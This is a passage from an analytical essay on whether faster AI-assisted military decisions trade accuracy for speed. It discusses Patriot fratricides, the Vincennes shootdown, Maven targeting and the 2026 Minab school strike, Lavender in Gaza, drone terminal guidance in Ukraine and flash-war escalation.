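In May 2026 the Air Force combined several AI tools to identify objects, match weapons to them and propose plans. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task the week before, and could do five or six in that time with the software, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. The Air Force was still analysing the data and had released no figures on how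 many of the plans would work.

### The Pentagon war game

The war game that Work described to Axios in 2021 seems to fit this pattern, since the less experienced officers won with AI's help. But the win alone does not show whether they decided faster, decided better or both. The organisers could have tested this by making the officers with AI wait before each move, which would have removed the speed advantage but kept the software's advice. If those officers had still won, better decisions would explain the win.

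Axios took the game as a sign that people and machines together can do better than either alone. Neither of the two teams it described was a machine playing by itself, so the game could support only the comparison with people alone. A machine-only team would have mattered most for Work's question, because it would have represented the Terminator.

### What is left of the dilemma

The speed argument assumes that machines decide faster than people but less well. In these experiments, the first premise holds for every kind of task, provided the machine is small or specialised enough. A large reasoning model can take 19 seconds over a move in Snake, which is slower than a human player. The second premise holds much less often. The fast machines were worse in most of the video games and in the trading simulation, but they were about as good as people in staff planning, and in DASH 3 the best one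 was better.

Where machines are faster and no worse, there is no trade-off between speed and quality. A careful military can then use them too, so a rival gains nothing by being willing to accept bad decisions.

The rival could still save the time that a person spends checking. If the aircraft needed an hour to reach the target after planning, the DASH 2 figures would give a total strike time of 76 minutes with human planning, 63 with software and an officer's check, and a little over 60 with software alone. The careful military would get about four fifths of the possible time saving while keeping the officer's check. Missile defence leaves no time for such a check, so the dilemma Work described remains in that case.

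These planning trials also tested only part of what officers do. The commander had already decided what to attack, and the judges assessed whether a plan would work. The trials did not test whether the attack was worth making, which is a question of judgement and closer to what crisis simulations with language models examine. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), Ohlund says the DASH trials are moving towards ambiguous problems in which people have to weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". It will be harder to measure what percentage of those decisions a machine gets right.

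## Fast machine decisions in actual wars

Researchers cannot rerun a war without the software, as they can a trial, so to judge what a fast machine gained or lost, they have to estimate what slower people would have done in its place. The longest record comes from air and missile defence, where armed forces have let machines fire for decades.

### How an automatic mode works

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar. Its computer compares each object's speed, height and path with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The system also sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It then ranks the threats and calculates when to launch. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must press a button to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets the criteria unless an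 operator stops it.

Suppose a missile flying at 1 kilometre a second appears on radar 60 kilometres away, and an interceptor flying at the same speed must hit it at least 10 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point in 50 seconds and the interceptor needs 10, so the crew must launch within 40 seconds. That may be enough for one missile, but if eight arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each.

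People make their decisions beforehand, as in Work's example of the 60 missiles, and if they set the wrong criteria, the machine will apply them very quickly.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and the battery had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. The battery's crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

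The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the computer to reclassify it. Waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile. The board also criticised the system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq might have had. Narrower criteria would have made the mistake less likely without slowing the system, though they might have missed a weapon nobody expected Iraq to have.

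On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire. When a ballistic missile seemed to be coming towards the battery, though there was none, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The officer meant only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

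The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period. Since many batteries could each see the same aircraft several times, the board estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce an average of two such mistakes in two million observations.

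The nine missiles are good evidence for letting a machine fire when time is short, but the two lost aircraft are weaker evidence that speed makes such mistakes unavoidable. A network link or better criteria might have saved the Tornado, and a clearer procedure might have saved the F/A-18, without slowing the interceptor launches. However, the board recommended giving operators more control, which could cause some delay in a heavy missile attack.

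### Stark and Vincennes

People also make fatal mistakes when they have only a few minutes. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not fire, and two missiles from the jet killed 37 of them. The ship's automatic gun, the Phalanx, could have shot at the missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby.

The following year, on 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and fighters shared. Some of the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

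The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis computer had the right information. It showed the aircraft climbing, and the aircraft was sending a civilian code. The investigators suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a large part. Captain David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, who was under less pressure because no gunboats were attacking him, saw the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

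A simple rule against firing at a climbing aircraft would have saved Flight 655, but it might have failed against a real attack, because some missiles climb before they dive. Still, it is hard to treat people as the accurate but slow alternative in air defence. The crew of *Stark* reacted too slowly, while the crew of *Vincennes* acted fast enough but misread a correct display.

### A thousand targets in a day

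A military defending against an incoming missile has to decide before it hits, while one choosing buildings to bomb mostly sets its own deadlines. Software for choosing these targets is therefore a different test of the argument for speed, even when it saves far more time than missile-defence software does.

The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work set up in April 2017 as deputy secretary of defense. It began with algorithms that searched drone video for objects analysts might miss. The current Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen and helps staff find, rank and assign targets. It is a decision support system, so a person is supposed to approve what it recommends.

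The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Five people familiar with the issue said both countries' forces were using Maven (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 11 March, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day.

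It is less clear how much time the software saved. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". But in *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) also said that coordinating targeting in the region took hours, down from weeks. The two figures probably describe different steps. If so, the second is closer to what an enemy would notice, because a target that software finds in seconds cannot be struck until staff have assigned an aircraft or missile to it.

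The value of the time saved depends on the target. If a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes, a kill chain that takes an hour will always miss it, while one that takes 15 minutes has a good chance of hitting it. The time saved matters much less for a barracks, which doesn't move. Stanley did not say how many of the 13,000 targets could move or how many strikes hit the wrong thing, so his figures cannot show how much the speed helped or how much it reduced accuracy.

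Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible. He treated whether more strikes bring victory as a separate question.

### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that, according to satellite images analysed by Amnesty International, the school was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Any record that still treated the school as part of the base was therefore about ten years out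 of date.

The missiles hit the school between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. on a school day. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. United Nations investigators found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school a short time apart. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the first missile hit the lower floor. Children then went upstairs, and the second missile hit them there.

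Counts of the dead vary. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, reports at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The highest of the main figures, at least 175, appears in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In every count, most of the dead were children.

By 11 March, within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary American military inquiry had found that the United States carried it out, although President Trump had tried to claim otherwise. The inquiry blamed outdated data, but investigators did not yet know how the data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Part of the explanation may be that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries (The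 New York Times, 2026).

An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. More than 120 days later, the government had not released its findings or directly accepted blame.

In September the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the school building was the intended point of impact. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the findings are not legally binding and that the White House and State Department rejected them.

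A missile can hit its "intended point of impact" without anybody meaning to kill children, for example when its operators choose a building that their records wrongly call military. The strike was therefore a different kind of mistake from a stray missile. It combined a clear goal with poor data, which Goldfarb and Lindsay considered dangerous.

### Why nobody caught the old record

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources believed this contributed directly to the Minab school strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If they are right, it was senior officials, rather than the software, who put speed ahead of checking the intelligence.

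Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the unpublished Pentagon review, were more critical of the AI. They said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg investigation, adds that Maven had reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

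The two accounts are compatible, because busy staff can save time both by accepting a recommendation and by dismissing the warning attached to it.

Specialists in civilian harm might have noticed the school, but according to Bloomberg they never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten specialists to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). At 13,000 targets in a month, ten people working 12 hours a day could give each target about 17 minutes, and one person could give each about 100 seconds. Some targets, such as warships at sea, hardly need this check, so the real times could be longer, but staffing would still matter a great deal.

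Checking the school need not have delayed the war. Suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes to compare a fixed target with a recent satellite image. Checking a thousand targets would take 333 hours, or one working day for 42 analysts. The United States chose when to begin, and the building had stood in the same place for years, so analysts could have checked it before the first strike. The United States could therefore have kept most of Maven's speed on the first day without accepting the error.

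The check would be harder to justify if the target had been found only ten minutes earlier and might soon drive away. A commander would have to weigh the risk of letting a missile launcher escape against the risk of hitting a school bus.

### What part AI played

Planners made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have prevented the attack still listed the embassy at its old address. Without AI, a staff working from the Iranian records could still have chosen the Minab school.

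AI can make errors more frequent by increasing the number of strikes, even if each strike is no more likely to be a mistake. Suppose one target record in a thousand is dangerously out of date. A staff that strikes 50 targets a day will make one such mistake every 20 days on average, and may notice the problem before the next one. A staff that strikes 1,000 targets a day will average one mistake a day. To keep the number of mistakes the same, the faster staff would need records that are 20 times as reliable.

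How far AI contributed in Minab is still in dispute. In March, officials said they were examining whether AI was to blame. According to The New York Times, Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts this, as EconoTimes describes Maven as informing a human decision.

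Knowing who gave the approval is less useful than knowing how long that person spent on the school, whether they saw the warning about old intelligence, and what would have happened if they had asked for another day. The Pentagon's review may include some of this information. Officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Representative Jason Crow wrote to the defence secretary on 13 October to ask for a release date.

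Congress heard about the problem in more general terms on 16 September, the day before the UN report came out. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval might not be enough to guarantee human control of decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the witnesses could explain the risk but were unlikely to reveal how Central Command had approved the target.

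### Twenty seconds for Lavender

People apparently failed to notice the error in Minab, but Israeli intelligence officers have described a system whose errors their army knew about and accepted. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six of them. They said that a program called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

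According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred people by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and then allowed its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and felt he had "zero added value as a human". This check could catch very few errors, because most people the program wrongly marked would also be men. The officers said some of them were police or civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants.

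The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers and the army disagree about what the program did and how carefully people checked its output, and outsiders have no access to the records that could settle this.

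If the officers' figures are right, a 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The investigation gave no error rate for officers who chose targets by hand, so this does not show that the program was less accurate than people. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the same work would take about 12,300 hours, or a month for 50 analysts working eight hours a day.

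A month is a long time in some battles, but this war lasted much longer, and a man's location changes from minute to minute while his membership in Hamas does not. The officers described a separate tool that alerted them when a suspect had entered his home, so the army could have checked identities slowly beforehand and still struck quickly after an alert. It would then have had fewer targets ready in the first weeks. By the officers' account, the army chose more targets over slower checks because commanders kept asking for more.

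The 90 percent figure also depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, which could not be settled by testing. One officer said the number of targets changed with that threshold. A lower threshold produces more names, with weaker evidence against each. Setting it requires judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because the army must decide how many bystanders' deaths to accept for each extra militant.

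Of all these cases, Lavender as the officers described it comes closest to the machine in Work's question. It was much faster, and its users relied on it even though they knew it was wrong about one time in ten. But people in Gaza suffered the consequences of its errors, and Hamas had no comparable system that Israel had to outpace. The officers' account shows that a military may accept bad decisions for the sake of speed even when no faster rival forces it to.

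### Maven's first years in Somalia

Supporters of military AI often argue that it will spare civilians. Work made this argument for autonomous weapons in 2021. Maven is a decision-support system, but it offers an early test of whether better recognition reduces harm to civilians. The military introduced it in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting the insurgent group Al Shabaab.

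*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, examines civilian harm from American operations in Somalia around the time Maven arrived. It finds that harm increased and that there is no evidence AI reduced it. The military has kept secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms and which ones did, so the analysis has to rely on the date the system arrived.

That is a serious limit, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had harmed the same number of civilians on average, total harm would have risen by 80 percent without any effect from AI. Comparing harm per strike would account for the increase in strikes, but looser rules could still make each strike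 more dangerous.

The best test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but that requires secret records. Without them, the Somali evidence counts against confident claims that Maven protected civilians, but it does not show that Maven led to more civilian deaths. It is also weak evidence about the effect of speed, since more strikes could result from faster targeting or from an order to strike more often.

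A 2019 attack in Syria shows more clearly what the software contributed. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven's algorithm detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that Barakat, a farm labourer, said he was on his way home in the vehicle with two friends. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

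If Barakat's account is true, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified who was in it. Without the software, they might never have noticed him. In that case three men would have got home, even though a human team would have done worse on a test of detection.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Most self-guiding machines in Ukraine are small attack drones, and many were made self-guiding largely for reasons other than speed.

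A pilot steers such a drone by video, wearing goggles that show what its camera sees. The signal often fails near the target because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the signal still works. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into it, usually over the last few hundred metres. The software takes over only the flying, since the pilot has already chosen the target.

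At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which is plenty of time for a practised pilot to steer. Suppose the pilot hits 60 percent of the time with a working link but loses the link on four flights out of five. The overall hit rate is then 12 percent. Software that hits 40 percent of the time, jammed or not, would more than triple the number of hits. Without jamming, the same software would lower the hit rate from 60 percent to 40.

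Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for CSIS that autonomous navigation had raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. On average, a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate, but fewer than one and a half at 75 percent. These rates were rough estimates from the field, and units may have used the better drones on easier targets, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

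The use of fibre-optic drones suggests that armies wanted autonomy mainly to overcome jamming rather than to speed up decisions. From 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian units used large numbers of these drones, which unwind a thin cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, and a person keeps control until impact. The drones would have been a poor substitute for autonomy if speed had been its main purpose, because their pilots react no faster than before. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, so self-guiding drones are still useful where it will not reach.

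With terminal guidance, nobody can call off the attack once the link has failed, even if the software drifts onto a nearby car or the soldiers it is following put up their hands. A pilot connected by cable could still call it off. But terminal guidance loses nothing compared with a pilot whose screen has gone blank, because that pilot would not have seen the surrender either.

Drones that choose their own targets would be a larger step. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. It navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images, which suggests that its designers expected to lose both satellite navigation and the radio link.

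Speed becomes a reason for autonomy when the target is also flying. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against the long-range Shahed drones that Russia sends at its cities. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour towards an oncoming Shahed at 185 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in just over two seconds. A pilot whose video arrives slightly late may miss, so software can help even when the radio link is perfect. Locking onto the wrong target is also less likely to kill anybody in an empty night sky than on a road, although falling wreckage can still hurt people.

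## Whether faster decisions can settle a war, and how they can widen it

The fourth premise of the speed argument is that winning fights that depend on speed can settle a war. An interceptor that reaches a Shahed drone in time may save a power station, but Russia can send more drones the next night. An advantage is strategically decisive only if it gets one side what it was fighting for or makes the other give up. The number of targets destroyed measures an air force's effort, and a government can strike thousands of targets without getting any closer to what it wants.

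### When the first hours can settle a war

The premise is strongest for a short war in which one side disables the other's command, forces or weapons before it can respond. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed around 300 aircraft, most of the Egyptian air force, in about three hours. Egypt's army then had to fight in the Sinai desert without air cover. The first morning had largely decided the war, which ended on 10 June.

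Speed mattered a great deal that morning, but fast decisions contributed very little, because Israeli planners had prepared the attack for years and nobody had to choose targets in a hurry. Ground crews could refuel and rearm an aircraft in about ten minutes, which let each one attack several times. Planners usually have more time to prepare the opening blow than any other part of a war, so faster decisions help least there. They help more afterwards, when the attacker has to find the launchers and headquarters that survived and have moved.

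Faster decisions might determine whether an invasion by sea succeeds. A fleet moving at 28 kilometres an hour needs about six hours to cross a strait 170 kilometres wide, and it is much more vulnerable there than its troops will be once they have landed. Imagine a coastal battery that launches one missile at the end of each kill chain. If people run the chain, it takes an hour and sinks a ship nine times out of ten, so the battery sinks 5.4 ships on average during the crossing. If a machine runs it, it takes 15 minutes and works only half the time, but the battery sinks 12. With enough such batteries the invasion fails, and the invader may need years to build another fleet, so the faster but worse machine has decided the war. However, this requires plenty of missiles. If the battery has only eight, it sinks four ships on average with the machine and still sinks 5.4 with people.

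Destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them requires far more accuracy. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, five will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only 0.6 percent. Five surviving conventional missiles would hardly change the outcome of a war, but five nuclear ones could destroy five cities. The attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. It would also have to act quickly because the launchers move, but it could not give up much accuracy for speed.

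### Stocks, factories and decoys

Russia tried to seize Kyiv in the first days of its 2022 invasion, failed, and went on fighting for years. In a war that long, the result depends heavily on how many shells, drones and soldiers each side can replace, and faster targeting may only use up an attacker's missiles sooner.

Suppose a defender has 2,000 launchers and builds 50 more a day. The attacker has 3,000 missiles, each of which destroys one launcher, and cannot replace them during the war. With slow targeting it fires 50 missiles a day, and the defender's stock stays at 2,000. With fast targeting it fires 100 a day, and by day 30 the defender has only 500 launchers left. The attacker has then used all its missiles, and by day 60 the defender has rebuilt its stock to 2,000. With slow targeting, the attacker would also have run out by day 60 and would face the same 2,000 launchers.

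The fast attacker gains a few weeks in which the defender is weak. That could win the war if the attacker has an army ready to invade, or if the defender's leaders lose their nerve. The attacker could also use the time to hit the defender's factories. If none of these things happens, the attacker's speed makes no difference to where the two sides stand two months later.

The defender can also adapt by using decoys. If half the objects that the fast system finds are decoys, the attacker's 3,000 missiles destroy only 1,500 launchers in 30 days. The defender builds as many in that time, so the period of weakness never comes. False information may do more damage than decoys, because it can make a force attack something it should have left alone. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that specialists brought together by the research organisation RAND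 feared commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that somebody had fed wrong information.

Cyberattacks are a useful test of whether speed can be decisive, because they can take effect almost immediately. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined 48 features that other scholars attribute to cyber conflict, including that it moves at network speed at the tactical level but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. According to Lohn, many people argue that the effects of cyberattacks have historically been small and reversible, and the limited part they played in Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives this view some support. Engineers can restore a computer from a backup, which they cannot do with a sunken ship. AI may make cyberattacks more damaging, and Lohn concludes that it will help attackers in some ways and defenders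 in others.

### Nine months of the Iran war

The 2026 Iran war is the largest test so far of whether fast targeting can achieve a political aim. Maven helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the first month. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and many other officials, which is about as close as a real campaign comes to disabling the enemy's command.

Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and other countries in the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. It responded faster than it had in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Some analysts took this as a sign that Iran had since changed its command structure so that it could keep fighting if it lost its leaders.

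The two governments agreed on a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to lead to peace, but fighting resumed on 8 July. The American and Israeli goals had included toppling Iran's government and ending its nuclear programme. *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close* (Becatoros, Magdy and Superville, 2026) reported in August that neither goal had been met and that the war had turned into a fight over the strait.

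The sides were still far from a deal in early November, when the United States carried out limited strikes on the Iranian island of Qeshm. Iran said it would reopen the strait only if Washington waived oil sanctions, ended its naval blockade and released frozen funds, according to Reuters' *Iran, US still far apart on deal to end war* (2026). *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that a few days later, after his party had done badly in the midterm elections, President Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress. On 1 December a Qatari official said mediators were still trying to revive the talks. As of 5 December, 280 days after the first strikes, the war had no end in sight, according to PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026).

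Much of this delay came from bargaining rather than targeting. During the November talks, an official briefed on them expected each government to respond to a proposal within 36 hours, while a senior Iranian official said there was no deadline. Maven could speed up the choice of targets, but it could not make either government accept the other's terms. Amdahl's law applies here too, since bargaining has been the slowest part of ending this war.

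Some of Iran's most effective weapons were also simple. Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) mentions Iranian reports that several ships had hit mines in the strait. A mine explodes under whatever ship sets it off, so in a sense its decision is instant and involves no judgement. But its strategic value comes from remaining in place for months and making captains afraid to sail, so a faster trigger would not make it more effective.

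The war is strong evidence that a large advantage in targeting speed is not enough to win, because Iran had nothing comparable to Maven and still kept its government and its hold over the strait. It is weaker evidence that speed did not help. American and Israeli strikes severely damaged Iran's conventional forces, and without Maven the campaign might have done less damage, or more Americans might have died. Toppling a government from the air is also an unusually ambitious aim. The same strikes might have counted as decisive if the aim had been to destroy a few hundred missile launchers. The war isn't over, so the outcome could still change.

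### What mistakes cost politically

In November 2011, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts during a confused fight near the Afghan frontier. Pakistan responded by closing the roads NATO used to supply its forces in Afghanistan for seven months. The benefit of saving a few minutes in that fight could hardly have outweighed these consequences.

Commanders cannot avoid such harm just by obeying the law. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support is needed for a settlement, divide a coalition, or lose the help of local informants. The policy adviser's question is hard to automate because no fixed rule settles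 it. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay with people, and thinks good oversight is a strategic advantage.

Faster targeting makes the problem worse even if the error rate stays the same. A staff that can strike only 50 targets a day will choose the 50 most valuable, while one that can strike 1,000 will also hit many that matter much less. If one strike in 1,000 is a disastrous mistake, and each disaster undoes the gains of 500 average strikes, then the expected harm from each strike is half the gain from an average one. Any target worth less than that is not worth hitting, even if the software found it in a second and the missile is free.

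The political effects of an error are hard to predict, though. Two weeks after USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iran's leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, the mistake brought about a result that Washington wanted. The effect of the Minab school strike on the 2026 war is also hard to isolate. The war became unpopular in the United States, but fuel prices rose at the same time and may have influenced more voters.

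### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Fast decisions can also make a war larger than either side intended. A flash war is unintended escalation caused by automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second,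 bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon resold these, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

Such a loop keeps growing only if the machines react strongly enough to each other. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute. Since the program sells 9 percent of the volume, every 100 contracts traded in one minute lead to 9*k* in the next. If *k* is 5, that makes 45, and the effect dies away after raising the volume to about 1.8 times its normal level. If *k* is above about 11.1, the volume grows every minute. At 12, for example, every 100 contracts lead to 108.

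The price of the futures fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Shares took longer to recover. Many automated traders had stopped buying because their programs treated the sudden fall as a possible fault in the data. With so few buyers left, some shares in large companies sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

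People still disagree about the cause. The exchange where the futures were traded disputed that the fund's order was to blame. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. If those orders contributed, some of the machines were reacting to false signals as well as to each other.

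### Why a war has no circuit breaker

The safeguard that stopped the futures trading is a kind of circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when a price moves too far too quickly. A breaker for the whole stock market existed in 2010, but the fall was not large enough to trigger it. In June 2010 regulators began to introduce breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. During the pause, programs that react to recent trades have no new trades to react to, and people can check whether any news explains the fall. Buyers who think the price is too low can then return.

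Paul Scharre has long warned of a flash war, and he pointed out in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes of stock exchanges. An exchange can stop everyone at once because all the trades in its market go through it, but no authority can do that to two armies. A government can build a pause into its own weapons. If the enemy's weapons don't pause too, though, it may lose ships while it waits, and the salvo model shows how much an unanswered first strike can be worth. Nor can a sinking be reversed afterwards, as an exchange can cancel trades. Market crashes are also slowed by traders who profit from buying when prices fall too far, and armies under attack have no similar incentive to hold their fire.

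Suppose that two automated forces clash by accident and each answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it has just suffered. After 20 rounds the attacks are 38 times as large as the first. If each round takes a day, leaders have almost three weeks to stop the exchange, but if each takes 10 seconds, they have 200 seconds. Faster machines reduce the time in which somebody might telephone the other side, even though each response is no more violent. If each force instead answered with 0.8 times what it suffered, the exchange would die out after doing about five times the damage of the first attack, however fast the machines were. The strength of the programmed response therefore matters at least as much as its speed.

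Military machines can widen a war even when they work correctly. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose but doesn't know that it is crossing the other side's red line. If a drone fires because of a software fault, the escalation is accidental, but a drone that correctly follows orders to shoot at anything within five kilometres could cause inadvertent escalation if the enemy regards that area as its own.

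There are good reasons to doubt that a flash war would go far. The forces in contact would soon run out of loaded weapons, and bringing up more takes hours or days, during which governments could decide to stop. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war in history, although accidents have often raised tensions. But a government that has just lost several ships may not want to stop, even if it knows the fight began with an error. Two minutes of automated fighting could start an ordinary war that people carry on deliberately.

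### RAND's wargame

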